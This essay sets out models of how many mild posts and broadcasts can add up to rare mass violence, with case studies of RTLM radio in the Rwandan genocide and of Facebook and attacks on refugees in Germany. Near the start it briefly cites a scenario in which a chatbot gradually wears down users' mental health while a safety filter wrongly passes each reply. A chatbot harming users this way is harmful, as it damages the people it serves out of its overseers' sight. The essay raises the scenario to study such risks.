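# When many small content harms add up to rare violent events

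## What it means for small harms to add up

Communal violence is violence between groups that differ in religion, ethnicity or origin, including one-sided attacks. It ranges from lynchings to genocide. Hostile content often comes before it, such as hate radio in Rwanda in 1994, WhatsApp rumours in India in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook posts in Myanmar. AI-made images and chatbot answers are more recent examples, and there is much less evidence about them. Researchers disagree about how much of the violence such content causes, partly because most of it looks fairly harmless piece by piece. The harm from a single post, message or AI output is a small content harm if a reviewer who saw only that item would judge the harm minor.

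Facebook faced this problem after the 2020 US presidential election, when "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that the election was fraudulent, grew very fast on the site. Within weeks, on 6 January 2021, the US Capitol was attacked. The attack was political rather than communal violence, but the moderation problem is the same. In an internal report that BuzzFeed News published in 2021, a Facebook task force said it could not act on posts and comments because they "individually tended not to violate" the rules. It could remove a whole group only once it passed a violation threshold. Looking back at the network, the task force concluded that the harm was "more than the sum of its parts".

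Small harms can add up because of reviewing errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI safety, describes a chatbot that slowly wears down the mental health of many users while a safety filter wrongly passes reply after reply. It is harder to explain how small harms add up when the reviewer makes no mistake. A post with a one in ten billion chance of contributing to a death is minor, and someone who passes ten billion such posts has been right about every one, but it would be wrong to conclude that their combined harm is minor too. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn against the same error with AI systems, where a clean sample of outputs is taken to show that sustained use is safe.

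A tail event is a rare event far more severe than the usual outcome, such as a massacre or a multi-city riot. (Usually, nothing happens after a hateful post.) An aggregate pathway is a route to severe harm through many small content harms rather than one dangerous act, such as giving someone instructions for a bomb. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a likelihood for each step. Building a threat model for an aggregate pathway requires knowing how the small harms combine and what it would mean for content to have caused part of a massacre.

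### Causing a tenth of the violence

Suppose that 500 people die in a wave of riots, and that 450 would have died if a certain body of content had never circulated. The content's attributable share, meaning the fraction of the violence that would not have happened without it, is 50 out of 500, or a tenth. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the formula:

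share = (P(D) − P(D | no exposure)) / P(D)

Here P(D) is the average risk in the whole population and P(D | no exposure) is the risk among people without the exposure. Violence complicates this comparison because people whom a broadcast never reached can join, or die in, a riot that its listeners started. Their risk is therefore not what it would have been in a country with no broadcast. Violence in places the content did not reach, caused by people or events in places it did, is called spillover. If there is much spillover, a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed places will understate the share.

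It may be impossible to tell which fifty deaths the content helped cause, and it need not have been the sole cause of any of them. Each killing also needed attackers, a grievance, a weapon and probably police who stayed away. *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes, explains the standard way of thinking about this, which the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. Component causes that are not enough alone combine to produce a case, and if any one of them had been missing, that case would not have occurred.

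As Levine points out, shares for different causes usually sum to more than 100 per cent, because one case can depend on several of them. Suppose that timely policing would have prevented 400 of the 500 deaths, and that the riots' organisers were necessary for 450. The shares are then 80 per cent for the police, 90 per cent for the organisers and 10 per cent for the content, or 180 per cent altogether. This means the content can still have contributed to deaths even if organisers drove most of the killing, and its contribution does not excuse the organisers.

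The share can also understate the content's involvement. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, look at people who have acquired two sets of causes, either of which would have been enough. A militiaman persuaded by the radio and also ordered to kill by his commander would have killed for either reason alone. The share doesn't attribute that death to the radio, even if the broadcast led him to act.

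Levine's main complaint is that an attributable share means little until somebody specifies the intervention. "Without the content" could mean jamming a transmitter, deleting posts, or shutting off the internet for a week. These would have different effects, because people who lose one source of news turn to another, and a shutdown also stops messages that calm people down.

### Independent chances

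The simplest way for small harms to add up is multiplication. If a chatbot produces a billion outputs a day, and each has a one in ten billion chance of contributing to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the result is an attack every ten days, or about 36 a year. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other illustrations below unless a source is given.) An auditor who read a million outputs would have a one in ten thousand chance of seeing one that contributed to an attack.

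In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used figures on Down's syndrome to show that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per thousand births, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half of all cases. Mothers of 40 and over, whose risk was many times higher, accounted for 13 per cent. A programme that monitored only the high-risk group would have missed most cases.

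The number of attacks rises in proportion to the number of outputs, so ten per cent more outputs bring ten per cent more attacks. The total is large only because there are so many outputs.

Independent chances are also unlikely to produce a tail event, because they spread attacks across the year and the country. At 36 attacks a year, three or more would fall on the same day only about once in eighteen years. But independence is a strong assumption for AI. It fails when outputs are correlated, meaning that they err in the same direction at the same time because they come from one model or one setting. If a faulty setting caused all 36 attacks on a single day, the annual total would be unchanged, but the country would have had something much closer to a pogrom.

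### A shift of the whole population

Rose's larger argument was about averages. The reason one person has high blood pressure and a neighbour does not is different from the reason high blood pressure is common in London and absent among Kenyan nomads. Blood pressure was higher across London's whole population, not just in an extra group of sick people, so more people were above the threshold that doctors call disease.

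In a hypothetical population of 100 million people, readiness for violence against another group follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Only people more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 3,200 of them, are ready to attack. A year of hostile content then raises everyone's readiness by a tenth of a standard deviation, a change that a survey of a few hundred people would probably miss. The number of people ready to attack rises by half, to about 4,800.

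The same nudge raises the number of people beyond 2 standard deviations by only 26 per cent, and the number beyond 5 by 67 per cent. Under a population shift, then, small changes have a moderately disproportionate effect, which is larger for rarer behaviour. The number of people past the line still rises gradually as content increases, with no sudden jump.

Such a cause is hard to see by comparing individuals. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, gives an example from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 per cent of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Yet 95 per cent of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Similarly, hostile content could be almost useless for predicting who will attack and still be in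 the background of nearly every attack.

When an average falls, more people end up below a low cutoff, but how many more depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Schmidt (2013), in *Beyond Uncertainty Factors*, reports a well-known calculation by the toxicologist Bernard Weiss that if mean IQ fell by 5 points in a population of 100 million, the number of people scoring below 70 would grow from 6 million to 9.4 million. A normal curve with the usual standard deviation of 15 points gives about 2.3 million and 4.8 million instead.

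Real distributions also don't always shift uniformly. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, which used surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, found that as average weight rose, the heaviest women gained much more than the lightest, who hardly changed. Hostility seems quite likely to follow a similar pattern, since people who already dislike a group are the ones who seek out content against it. If the mean stays the same and the spread widens by a tenth, the number of people past the line rises from 3,200 to almost 14,000. If only moderate people move, and not far, the number stays at 3,200. Average attitudes in a poll are therefore a weak guide to how many people are in the tail.

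*Incitement, genocide, genocidal terror, and the upstream role of indoctrination* (Richter, Markus and Tait, 2018) proposes applying Rose's idea to genocide, with indoctrination as the exposure that makes a whole population more susceptible. This remains a proposal, and the calculation needs a scale of readiness for violence with a known distribution, which is much harder to obtain than a blood pressure reading.

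### Thresholds

In a population shift each person decides alone, but in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model each person joins in once enough others have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of an imagined crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 riot.

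If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds differ only in one person's slightly greater reluctance, but a newspaper would wrongly describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker.

In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a less artificial crowd, whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. He could find no obvious sociological reason for the jump, which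 results from how people's decisions affect one another.

Chance also has a large effect on whether a crowd riots. Suppose random crowds of 100 gather in a city whose residents have the evenly spaced thresholds of the first example. About 37 per cent of the crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent will contain one instigator and nobody willing to follow him, so over half the gatherings will end with at most one rioter. Two cities with the same grievances and the same media could therefore have quite different histories by chance alone.

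Content can affect such a crowd by lowering someone's threshold, by exaggerating how many people are already out, or by producing the person who starts the riot. If one post lowers one man's threshold from 2 to 1, 99 of the 100 rioters are attributable to it. In most other crowds, an identical post has no effect. The threshold model is therefore the clearest case of a small change having a disproportionate effect, but only when that change fills a gap in the crowd's thresholds.

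Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, question the knife-edge because real people do not follow thresholds exactly. They simulated crowds at Granovetter's critical point. With rigid thresholds, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. They then let each simulated person occasionally deviate from their threshold, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. Within 25 rounds, practically every crowd of 100 had reached full participation, because someone joined by error when the crowd would otherwise have stalled.

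With these small errors in the threshold model, the absence of one person no longer prevents a riot in a large crowd, so the most extreme sensitivity to a single post disappears. Outcomes in groups of ten stayed hard to predict. But the same errors could also start riots in crowds that had too few instigators, and in large crowds the general level of interest in rioting came to matter more than the exact arrangement of thresholds. A steady stream of minor content would plausibly raise that general level, so a population shift could make riots more likely under the threshold model too.

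There is some evidence that people wait for others before joining in. A complex contagion is one that passes to a person only after contact with several people who already have it. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review, cites studies in which recruitment to protests in Spain in 2011 and the spread of armed conflict in Damascus followed this pattern.

### Cascades

In a cascade, each event sets off others directly. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further shares or violent acts that each one sets off. One event leads to an average of R more, and those lead to R² more, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1−R) when R is below 1. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the same formula for the average size of a disease outbreak. The average chain has 2 events when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99.

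The effect of a small change in R depends on its current value. A 10% increase raises the average chain from 2 events to 2.2 if R starts at 0.5, but from 10 to 100 if it starts at 0.9. Above 1, there is no finite average, and some chains keep growing until they run out of people. Even when R is close to 1, most chains end after a few events, and the tail events are the few chains that run very long.

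The average can also hide how much of the spreading is done by a few people. According to the Facebook report that BuzzFeed News published, 0.3 per cent of the people who invited others to Stop the Steal groups sent 30 per cent of the invitations.

Shares and violent acts have separate reproduction numbers, and the limited evidence suggests that the number for shares is often closer to the critical point, where small pushes have very large effects. In *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021) analysed about 900 million time-stamped events from Twitter, Telegram, Weibo and three other platforms. Nearly 20 per cent of the hashtag series lay within 5 per cent of the critical point, and those series contained 53 per cent of all events. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano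 and colleagues (2015) estimated that each US mass killing with firearms incites at least 0.30 new ones, with the raised risk lasting 13 days on average. At 0.30, the average chain is 1.4 killings long, including the first, which is far below the range where chain length rises steeply.

Even the 0.30 figure is disputed. *When severe violence becomes a script* reports that one later team, using a different definition and model, found no clustering of mass killings beyond chance. Another found that shootings increase news coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. *Linking Immuno-Epidemiology Principles to Violence* questions whether R carries over from disease, because seeing one violent act rarely makes anyone violent. Repeated exposure may be needed, which is closer to a threshold than to an infection. A mass shooter acting alone is also a doubtful stand-in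 for a mob, and R may well be higher where crowds and reprisals are involved.

### Telling the four apart

How much violence a platform can prevent by removing hostile content depends on the mechanism. Suppose it removes a tenth of that content. If the chances are independent, this prevents a tenth of the attacks the content was causing. Under the population shift above, it reduces the number of extra people past the line by about 12 per cent. In a cascade where the removal lowers R from 0.99 to 0.89, the average chain shrinks from 100 events to about 9. In a threshold crowd, the removal may have no effect or may prevent the whole riot.

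If each piece of content carries a small, independent chance of prompting an attack, attacks should rise and fall with the volume of content but otherwise look random in time and place, and the attackers should have no link to one another. A population shift should also increase milder acts such as insults and vandalism, though by a smaller percentage than killings. A study that compares heavy and light users within one country may not detect this shift. Rose gave the example of a population in which everybody smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers comparing its members would conclude that lung cancer is genetic. Detecting the shift requires comparing different populations, or one population's past and present.

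A telling sign of thresholds is that similar towns with similar content have very different outcomes. Granovetter suggested inferring people's thresholds from the order in which they joined, and described a test of this idea on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. The threshold method predicted outcomes far better than ordinary statistics when women's background characteristics explained more than half of the variation in their thresholds, and worse when they explained less. He also said it would count against the model if most people turned out to act regardless of what others do.

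In a cascade, some events should follow others after a delay. *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* shows how to estimate R from the sizes of many separate chains. Geographic spread is another clue. *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots* (2017) fitted an epidemic model to national police records and found a wave of rioting detectable even in places with very few incidents. But distance is not a reliable test. *Media coverage, fake news, and the diffusion of xenophobic violence* notes that news coverage can spread an example across a country without anyone travelling.

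These traces overlap, and mixtures are probably normal. Notarmuzi and colleagues found that about half of their hashtag series fit a model of repeated exposure better than a model of single exposure. Among the most popular Twitter hashtags, those on political and controversial topics fit the repeated-exposure model better, while those on music and television fit the single-exposure model better. This split by topic comes from a qualitative reading of a few dozen hashtags.

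The most persistent confusion is between contagion and a common cause. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins. They are responding to the rain, not to each other, but an observer who could see only the umbrellas might suspect contagion. A broadcast or viral post can likewise prompt many people separately, so a burst of attacks just after it fits a common cause as well as it fits a cascade. The most useful evidence comes from places the content did not reach. If violence also rises there soon after it rises in a neighboring place, people or events must have spread it.

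## Rwanda, 1994: measuring the effect of hate radio

Rwanda has a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority, which made up about a tenth of the population in 1991. The Tutsi had historically been the ruling elite. After independence from Belgium in 1962, Hutu politicians ran a one-party state, and repeated violence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 an army of Tutsi refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda. The government and the RPF signed a peace agreement in August 1993, but it did not last. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists seized the government within days, and soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians began killing Tutsi across the country. They had killed at least 500,000 by the time the RPF defeated them in July.

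Most Rwandans got their news from the radio. Hutu hardliners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993, and Dissent's *Echoes of Violence* says it quickly overtook the stiff government station, Radio Rwanda, because of its virulence, humour and style. RTLM's presenters called Tutsi *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. Once the genocide began, they called for their extermination and sometimes told the killers where to find particular people. A UN tribunal later convicted the station's founders.

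Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. The US Defense Department estimated that this would cost about $4 million, and State Department officials decided against jamming. Opponents cited Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. Whether jamming would have saved many lives depends on how much of the killing RTLM caused. *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) notes that researchers have long disagreed about this. Some consider the radio highly consequential, and others think its effects are overstated.

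### Hills as a natural experiment

Comparing regions that could hear RTLM with regions that could not would be misleading, because the station's listeners may already have differed from other Rwandans. Its main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west, a heavily Hutu area where the hardliners had their political base. *Propaganda and Conflict*, by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), avoids this problem by using differences in reception caused by hills. FM radio travels roughly in straight lines, so two villages at the same altitude and the same distance from a transmitter can have very different reception if a hilltop blocks the signal to one of them. The hilltop's position is unrelated to how the villagers feel about Tutsi.

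Yanagizawa-Drott used radio engineers' software and a digital map to predict, for every 90-metre square, whether an ordinary receiver would pick up RTLM. This gave the share of each village's area that had reception. He then compared villages only with others in the same commune, a small local district, and estimated an equation of this form:

log(people prosecuted) = β × coverage + controls + commune effect

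The controls include distance to the transmitter, altitude and how hilly the village is. If the remaining differences in coverage are close to random, they should be unrelated to a village's other characteristics. He found no significant relationship between these differences and population, population density, the direction of the slope, or distance to towns, roads and the border.

Participation is harder to measure. Nobody counted the killers in 1994, so Yanagizawa-Drott used prosecutions in the gacaca courts, the local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to handle genocide cases. About 77,000 people faced charges for organised crimes, which he calls militia violence, and another 432,000 for attacks as individuals. His sample covers 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

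The estimates of β for total violence are around 0.5, which means that a village with full coverage had 62 to 69 per cent more people prosecuted than one with none. But few villages had close to full coverage. Coverage averaged 19 per cent of a village's area, and an increase of one standard deviation, a more typical difference between villages, raised participation by 12 to 13 per cent. For militia violence, low coverage made no visible difference, and participation rose sharply only past a critical level. This is roughly what a threshold model would predict, although the margins of error are wide. The effect was weaker in communes where more Hutu had been to primary school, possibly because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

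The number of prosecutions in a village might reflect how eager its residents were to go to court rather than how many people they killed. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore looked at a household survey from 1999 and 2000, in which women reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM reception was better. The increase was mainly among sons, which fits what historians know about whom the killers targeted, and it appeared only in households that had lived in the village during the genocide.

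He also repeated the main analysis for Radio Rwanda. If radio reception alone led to more killing or more prosecutions, this station should have shown an effect too. It showed no statistically significant effect. This is useful evidence that RTLM's content mattered, but it isn't a clean test, because Radio Rwanda had carried some anti-Tutsi propaganda before the genocide and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect about as large as RTLM's.

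### Violence beyond the signal

Militia violence in a village also depended on radio reception in nearby villages. When coverage among people living within 10 kilometres was one standard deviation (18 percentage points) higher, about 48 per cent more people in the village faced prosecution for militia violence. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such effect from villages further away, and none on individual violence.

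Person for person, reception in a neighbouring village had only about a fifth as large an effect as reception in one's own. But the average village had 4,850 people, and another 96,600 (20 times as many) lived within 10 kilometres, so the neighbours' combined effect was about four times as large.

To estimate RTLM's attributable share, Yanagizawa-Drott set coverage to zero in every village and calculated how many people would still have taken part.

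| Type of violence | People prosecuted | RTLM's estimated contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, direct exposure only | 77,300 | 6,000 | 7.7% |
| Militia, with spillovers | 77,300 | 22,400 | 29.0% |
| Individual | 432,600 | 28,300 | 6.5% |
| Total, with spillovers | 509,800 | 50,700 | 9.9% |

Spillovers added about 16,000 militia participants to the 6,000 from direct exposure. A study that counted only the effect inside villages with reception would have missed nearly three-quarters of RTLM's effect on the militias, and would have put the station's share of all participation at under 7 per cent instead of 10. Any model that multiplies audience size by a risk per listener has the same problem, because it omits people who never heard the broadcast and joined because armed men arrived from the next valley.

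Perpetrators interviewed by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld described militia reinforcements who drove in from surrounding areas and pushed the locals to work harder. News of the broadcasts may also have spread by word of mouth, and the data cannot separate these two explanations for the spillovers. Errors in the reception map do not seem to fully account for them. If the software misjudged a village's own signal, some of that signal's effect could be wrongly attributed to coverage in neighbouring villages. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that this would produce a coefficient of about 0.16, but he found 2.04.

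The headline figure of 51,000 perpetrators is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is about 21,000, which implies a 95 per cent range of very roughly 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2 to 18 per cent of participation. The estimate for militia violence is firmer than the one for individual violence, which is less than two standard deviations from zero.

The one-tenth estimate is also a share of participants, not of deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates about 50,000 deaths by assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. The militias probably did most of the killing, so RTLM's share of the deaths could well be higher than a tenth. But all these figures depend on the assumption that the hardliners would not have found another way to reach people if RTLM had gone silent.

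### What the perpetrators said

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, the political scientist Scott Straus argues against the popular idea of RTLM as a "radio machete". In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Asked whether the radio had led them to take part in the attacks, 85 per cent of those who answered said no. None named radio as the most important reason they took part.

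Most of the perpetrators Straus interviewed said that somebody had recruited them in person. Local leaders and violent young men formed a core group, then went from house to house, or to markets, bars and public meetings, and collected other Hutu men for manhunts and roadblocks. The minority who said that radio had incited them were more likely to have led the killing and to have committed more of it. Straus is cautious about this result because the most violent men may have been the ones who liked the radio station RTLM.

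The timing of the broadcasts also counts against the popular view, though the thin record weakens this argument. Most of the killing took place in April, but the most extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. Of the 34 broadcasts that the UN tribunal transcribed, only four come from April, and 11 have no date. Straus also points out that the tribunal's judgment lists only about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed; even 20 times that number would be a tiny part of the genocide.

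Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" effect by emboldening hardliners, coordinating them and showing everyone else who was in charge. Other research supports the emphasis on recruitment in person. Rain on dirt roads made some places harder for armed groups to reach than others. Rogall (2021), in *Data and Code: Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, used these differences and found that each additional member of an armed group led to 7.3 more civilian perpetrators. *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, puts the number of soldiers and militiamen involved at about 50,000. If Rogall's ratio held for all of them, they brought in some 365,000 civilians, many times more than RTLM did on any estimate. In-person propaganda also helped prepare for this recruitment. Before 1994, villagers had to meet every Saturday for community work,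 where officials often spread propaganda, and *Preparing for Genocide* reports that each additional rainy Saturday lowered later civilian participation by 5 per cent.

None of this contradicts an attributable share of a tenth. A man whose neighbour recruited him would truthfully say that radio had nothing to do with it, even if the neighbour had acted because of RTLM. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a comment on an early draft of the radio study, argued that an estimate of RTLM's effect cannot disprove Straus's claim that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence.

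Rogall's result and the radio study fit together awkwardly in one respect. If RTLM increased militia numbers in neighbouring villages, and each armed man brought in seven civilians, individual violence should have risen there too. Yanagizawa-Drott found no clear sign of this, but his margin of error is wide enough to allow for a sizeable effect. If there was one, the estimate of a tenth would be too low.

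### Reception and listening

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) criticizes the radio study more directly. Gordon Danning, who worked for an American free-speech group, argues in it that reception is a poor proxy for listening. Rural Africans often listened to the radio together and carried radios to the fields, which in Rwanda were mostly on slopes, where the signal is better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard. The reception map might still have shown almost no coverage in his neighbourhood.

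This is a good objection to the precision of the estimate, but it mostly suggests that the estimate is too low. If people in villages without a signal heard RTLM anyway, the two groups of villages differed less in their listening than the map implies, and comparing them would understate the broadcasts' effect. The objection is more damaging if the errors follow a pattern. Danning suggests they might, because a government programme had resettled many households on hillsides or in valley bottoms, and their choice between the two may have depended on the same terrain that determines reception.

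*Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) provides some later evidence on whether people with radio reception listen more. For this study of Radio Rwanda's broadcasts under the post-genocide government, Blouin and Mukand phoned 154 of their subjects to ask about their listening habits. People in villages with predicted reception were more likely to listen regularly. But the survey covered a different station, two decades later, and only people with mobile phones. Blouin and Mukand also cite a survey in which about 20 per cent of Rwandans did most of their listening away from home.

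Danning's second argument is that the radio variable does not improve the predictions of Yanagizawa-Drott's model. He fitted the model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict participation in the rest, and repeated this for 100 random divisions of the data. The predictions correctly identified which of two villages had more participants 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio variable and 64.5 per cent without it.

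So RTLM reception was useless for predicting which villages would be most violent, but it could still have been a cause. A typical difference in coverage changed participation by about an eighth, while the number of people prosecuted varied enormously from village to village for other reasons. An effect of that size would hardly help rank villages, just as smoking was a poor guide to which British civil servants would die of lung cancer. The test does give some reason to worry that the result is fragile, particularly for individual violence, where the original effect was barely detectable.

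Danning also cites a 2017 study by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm that compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. But that comparison doesn't isolate the differences in reception caused by hills. Coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and the RPF's advance stopped the killing sooner, so the study could easily miss a real effect.

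In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary for his employer, FIRE, Danning accepts that RTLM's broadcasts helped people who were already killing, but doubts that they did much to inspire ordinary people to hate and kill. The radio study's results give him some support, since the effect on militias is larger and better established than the effect on everyone else.

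RTLM probably increased participation in the genocide, mostly through militias and the men they recruited, but most of the killing would probably have happened without it. The evidence contradicts the idea that the station turned listeners across the country into killers. Still, even the low end of the plausible range is thousands of additional perpetrators, so $4 million for jamming the station looks cheap.

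### Open calls to kill

During the genocide, RTLM broadcast calls to exterminate the Tutsi, each of which was a serious harm on its own. The station also spoke for the people in power. Its listeners learned that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and that it might treat those who refused as accomplices of the enemy. This threat was credible because the army and militias did kill thousands of Hutu who opposed them. A hostile post from a stranger gives its readers no comparable reason to act. So although Rwanda is good evidence that media can cause mass violence, it is very weak evidence that mild content can.

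RTLM's broadcasts in its first nine months are the closest thing to mild content in this case. Before April 1994 its programmes stereotyped Tutsi, blamed them for past oppression and treated them as allies of the rebels, but explicit calls to kill Tutsi civilians came later. A village that could hear the later broadcasts could generally hear the earlier ones too, so Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate combines the effects of both. Straus's study leaves out any conditioning that took place before the genocide. Neither study shows whether the earlier programmes made listeners readier to act on the later ones.

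## Germany, 2015–2019: Facebook outages, a deletion law and attacks on refugees

In August 2015 Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany would welcome large numbers of refugees from the war in Syria and other conflicts. More than 1.3 million people arrived in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on refugees and their housing rose sharply. Over the same period Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against taking in refugees, had the largest Facebook following of any German party. Unlike the main established parties, it let anyone post on its page and published no rules against abuse.

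Most of what Germans wrote about refugees online was far milder than RTLM's broadcasts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) scored several hundred thousand German tweets containing the word "refugee" with a Google program that estimates what fraction of readers would find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score was 0.41, the same as for the sentence "I don't like refugees". Only 3 per cent of the tweets reached 0.8, a common cutoff for hate speech and the score for "Refugees are trash". The sample included only tweets that were still on the site, so the original mix was probably somewhat worse. A moderator reading most of these tweets one at a time would have had little reason to worry, so Germany is a much closer test of the aggregate pathway than Rwanda.

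### Comparing towns week by week

Attacks on refugees were more common in weeks when people posted more about refugees, but this alone is weak evidence that the posts caused the attacks. People post about attacks after they happen, and a frightening news story can lead to both posts and attacks. Towns with many AfD followers may also have more violent racists.

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tried to get around these problems. A 2019 draft, Müller and Schwarz (2019), sets out the design in detail. It uses 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks, from January 2015 to February 2017. For each week, Müller and Schwarz counted the posts on the AfD's page that contained the word "refugee", which averaged 84. For each municipality, they counted the people who had been active on the page, after finding a home town for 39,632 of its 93,806 users.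 They then estimated an equation of this form:

attacks per refugee = β × (local users per person × refugee posts that week) + controls + municipality effect + week effect

The municipality effect removes lasting differences between towns, such as whether a town has an established neo-Nazi scene. The week effect removes anything that changed attacks equally across the country, such as a national news story. β then measures whether attacks rose more, when posts about refugees were frequent, in towns with many AfD page users than in other towns.

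In the 2019 draft, the AfD's share of the vote did not predict the same pattern once Müller and Schwarz had accounted for Facebook users. Posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees either. The link between anti-refugee posts and attacks was also weaker when the 2016 European football championship, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election drew attention away from refugees.

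According to a later paper by the same economists, the published version links one standard deviation more AfD Facebook users per person to a 10 per cent higher probability of an incident in a given week. The average municipality had one incident every 149 weeks, so a 10 per cent increase would mean roughly one extra incident every 29 years. No resident would notice an increase that small, which is visible only across thousands of towns.

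The estimated size of the effect has varied more between versions of the paper than its direction. The 2019 draft gives a figure of 35 per cent, but for a different comparison. It compares weeks with many refugee posts to weeks with few, in two cities one standard deviation apart in AfD users, and counts attacks relative to the number of asylum seekers. An even earlier version put the headline effect at 50 per cent, as Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* pointed out when the research made the news in 2018.

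None of these percentages is the share of attacks that Facebook caused. If Facebook had made attacks more likely in every town by the same amount, the week effect would have absorbed the whole increase and β would be zero. In a newspaper interview quoted by Techdirt, the researchers estimated that the effect caused one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence in Germany. That figure happens to match the estimate for Rwandan radio, but it dates from the 2018 draft and should carry much less weight.

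### The Nutella page

People who are active on the AfD's page differ from their neighbours in more than their use of Facebook, so Müller and Schwarz added a second measure of Facebook use that was unrelated to politics: activity on the page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. People of all classes and in all regions eat Nutella, whereas fans of Bayern Munich or BMW are more likely to cluster in particular places or income groups. Towns with more users of the Nutella page per person also had more attacks in weeks when the AfD's page carried many posts about refugees.

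Müller and Schwarz used Nutella fans to measure Facebook use because nobody expects them to be unusually hostile to refugees. If towns with many of them show the same pattern, general Facebook use is a more likely explanation than local extremism. Techdirt joked that the study might equally suggest that eating Nutella leads to violence against refugees, but a better objection is that the data are sparse. Müller and Schwarz could locate only 21,915 Nutella users, about five per municipality, and found none in more than a quarter of municipalities. However, random errors of this kind usually hide a relationship rather than create one.

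### When the connection failed

The main evidence that Facebook caused some of the attacks comes from accidental internet outages. Germany's internet infrastructure was poor for a rich country, and local connections sometimes failed for days. Müller and Schwarz identified 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. Local posts and comments on the AfD's page fell during these outages, so people had not all switched to their phones. Attacks were 70 per cent lower than average, and they no longer rose with the number of refugee posts in the rest of the country. If posts and attacks had been correlated only because people post about attacks, an outage would have reduced the posts but not the attacks.

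The 70 per cent figure is very uncertain because, at the average rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain only about two incidents, so the estimate depends on the absence of very few attacks. To check for coincidence, Müller and Schwarz simulated 313 outages at random, repeated this 500 times, and got a weaker result than the real one 97 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

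Oddly, the outages seem to have removed the link between posts and attacks in towns with low Facebook use as well as in those with high use. Müller and Schwarz think this is because an outage cuts people off from social media completely. But losing the internet for days could also affect potential attackers in other ways. As evidence against that explanation, they found no additional effect in places where general internet use was high.

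Eight nationwide Facebook outages provide a cleaner test because the rest of the internet still worked, although eight is a small sample. In those weeks too, a rise in posts about refugees was no longer associated with more attacks in towns with many AfD users.

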